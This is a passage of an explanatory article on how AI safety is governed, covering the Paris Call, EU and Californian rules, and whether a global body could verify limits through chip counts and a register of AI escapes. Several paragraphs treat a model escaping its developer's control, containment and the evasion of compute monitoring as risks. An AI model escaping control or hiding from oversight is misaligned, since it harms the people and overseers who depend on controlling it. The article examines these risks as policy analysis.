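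Smaller groups of countries and companies can move faster but agree on less. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts would serve part of the purpose of the scientists' register. But the Paris Call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

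### Which dangers the rules cover

Harm from products built for profit is the best covered of Hinton's three kinds of danger, at least in Europe. Besides the AI Act, the EU has the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest social networks assess the risks their algorithms create and offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under this law into the sexual images that Grok produced. California requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and people harmed by a violation can sue. Lawmakers find these harms easier to regulate because the victims can describe them and courts know how to value an injury.

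Rules against malicious use are more uneven. Fraud and hacking are crimes almost everywhere, whatever tools the criminal used. The AI Act and the state laws also require developers to consider whether their models could help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a power station. But nobody can enforce these duties against a copy of an open model on a criminal's own computer. The AI Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it doesn't restrict the autonomous weapons that Hinton fears governments will build.

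Existing rules are weakest on AI acting on its own. SB 53 lists a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to assess the risk of losing control. Under both, though, the developer chooses most of the tests and judges most of the results. No government has set a level of controllability that a model must reach, mainly because researchers don't know how to measure controllability. Better containment, which the scientists want, would be easier to require, because an inspector can check whether a computer has a network connection without understanding the model running on it.

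### Whether a global body could work

The usual objection to international limits on AI is that nobody could verify them. Software is easy to copy and hide, and Hinton himself thinks inspectors would need access to all of a country's servers. But training a large model takes a great deal of hardware. Suppose an AI chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed on average. To reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), a developer needs

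10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

which would use about as much electricity as a town. Only a few companies make such chips, so inspectors could start from sales records and power consumption. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, build on this idea. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, and they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs. Members would track chips and check how their owners use them.

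Chip counting gets harder as algorithms improve. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year for the same result, they would need about 1,100 chips after three years instead of 29,000, and a government could hide that many in an ordinary warehouse. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some kinds of research, but research is much harder to police than a data centre, and a ban would restrict what scientists may study. Their plan might delay a secret project by years, but it couldn't rule one out forever.

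The body proposed in the scientists' letter would depend less on inspections, because a company that a model breaks into may notice and can report it even if the developer stays silent. A register would still miss escapes that harmed nobody outside the laboratory, which offer lessons with the least harm.

Governments also object on grounds of sovereignty. Frontier models are valuable to armies and spies, and few states would let foreign officials examine them. The United States has been reluctant even with close allies. Until 11 October, according to Reuters, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. One answer is to leave enforcement to each country, as aviation does. Countries accept common rules for aircraft because their airlines want to land abroad, and access to the European market could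 give AI companies a similar motive. But a government can enforce the rules leniently on its own leading companies. Unlike airlines, AI companies also have military secrets to protect, so an AI register would probably have to keep some reports confidential for a long time.

A global body without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading AI companies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. China has been more open to a global body but wants influence over it. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, which the United States is unlikely to join.

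Supporters can reply that such bodies often start without some of the main powers. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968, but China and France, which both had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. That precedent helps their case less if Hinton is right about the timing. Constantin reports that Hinton told the Guardian in October that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt.

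But American policy has changed faster than that. In 2026 the Trump administration went from opposing state safety laws to forcing a company to withdraw its models, and it dropped the block on British testing two days before the scientists published their letter. It made these decisions for its own reasons. An agreement to share reports of AI escapes would require much less of it than a treaty limiting what American companies may build.
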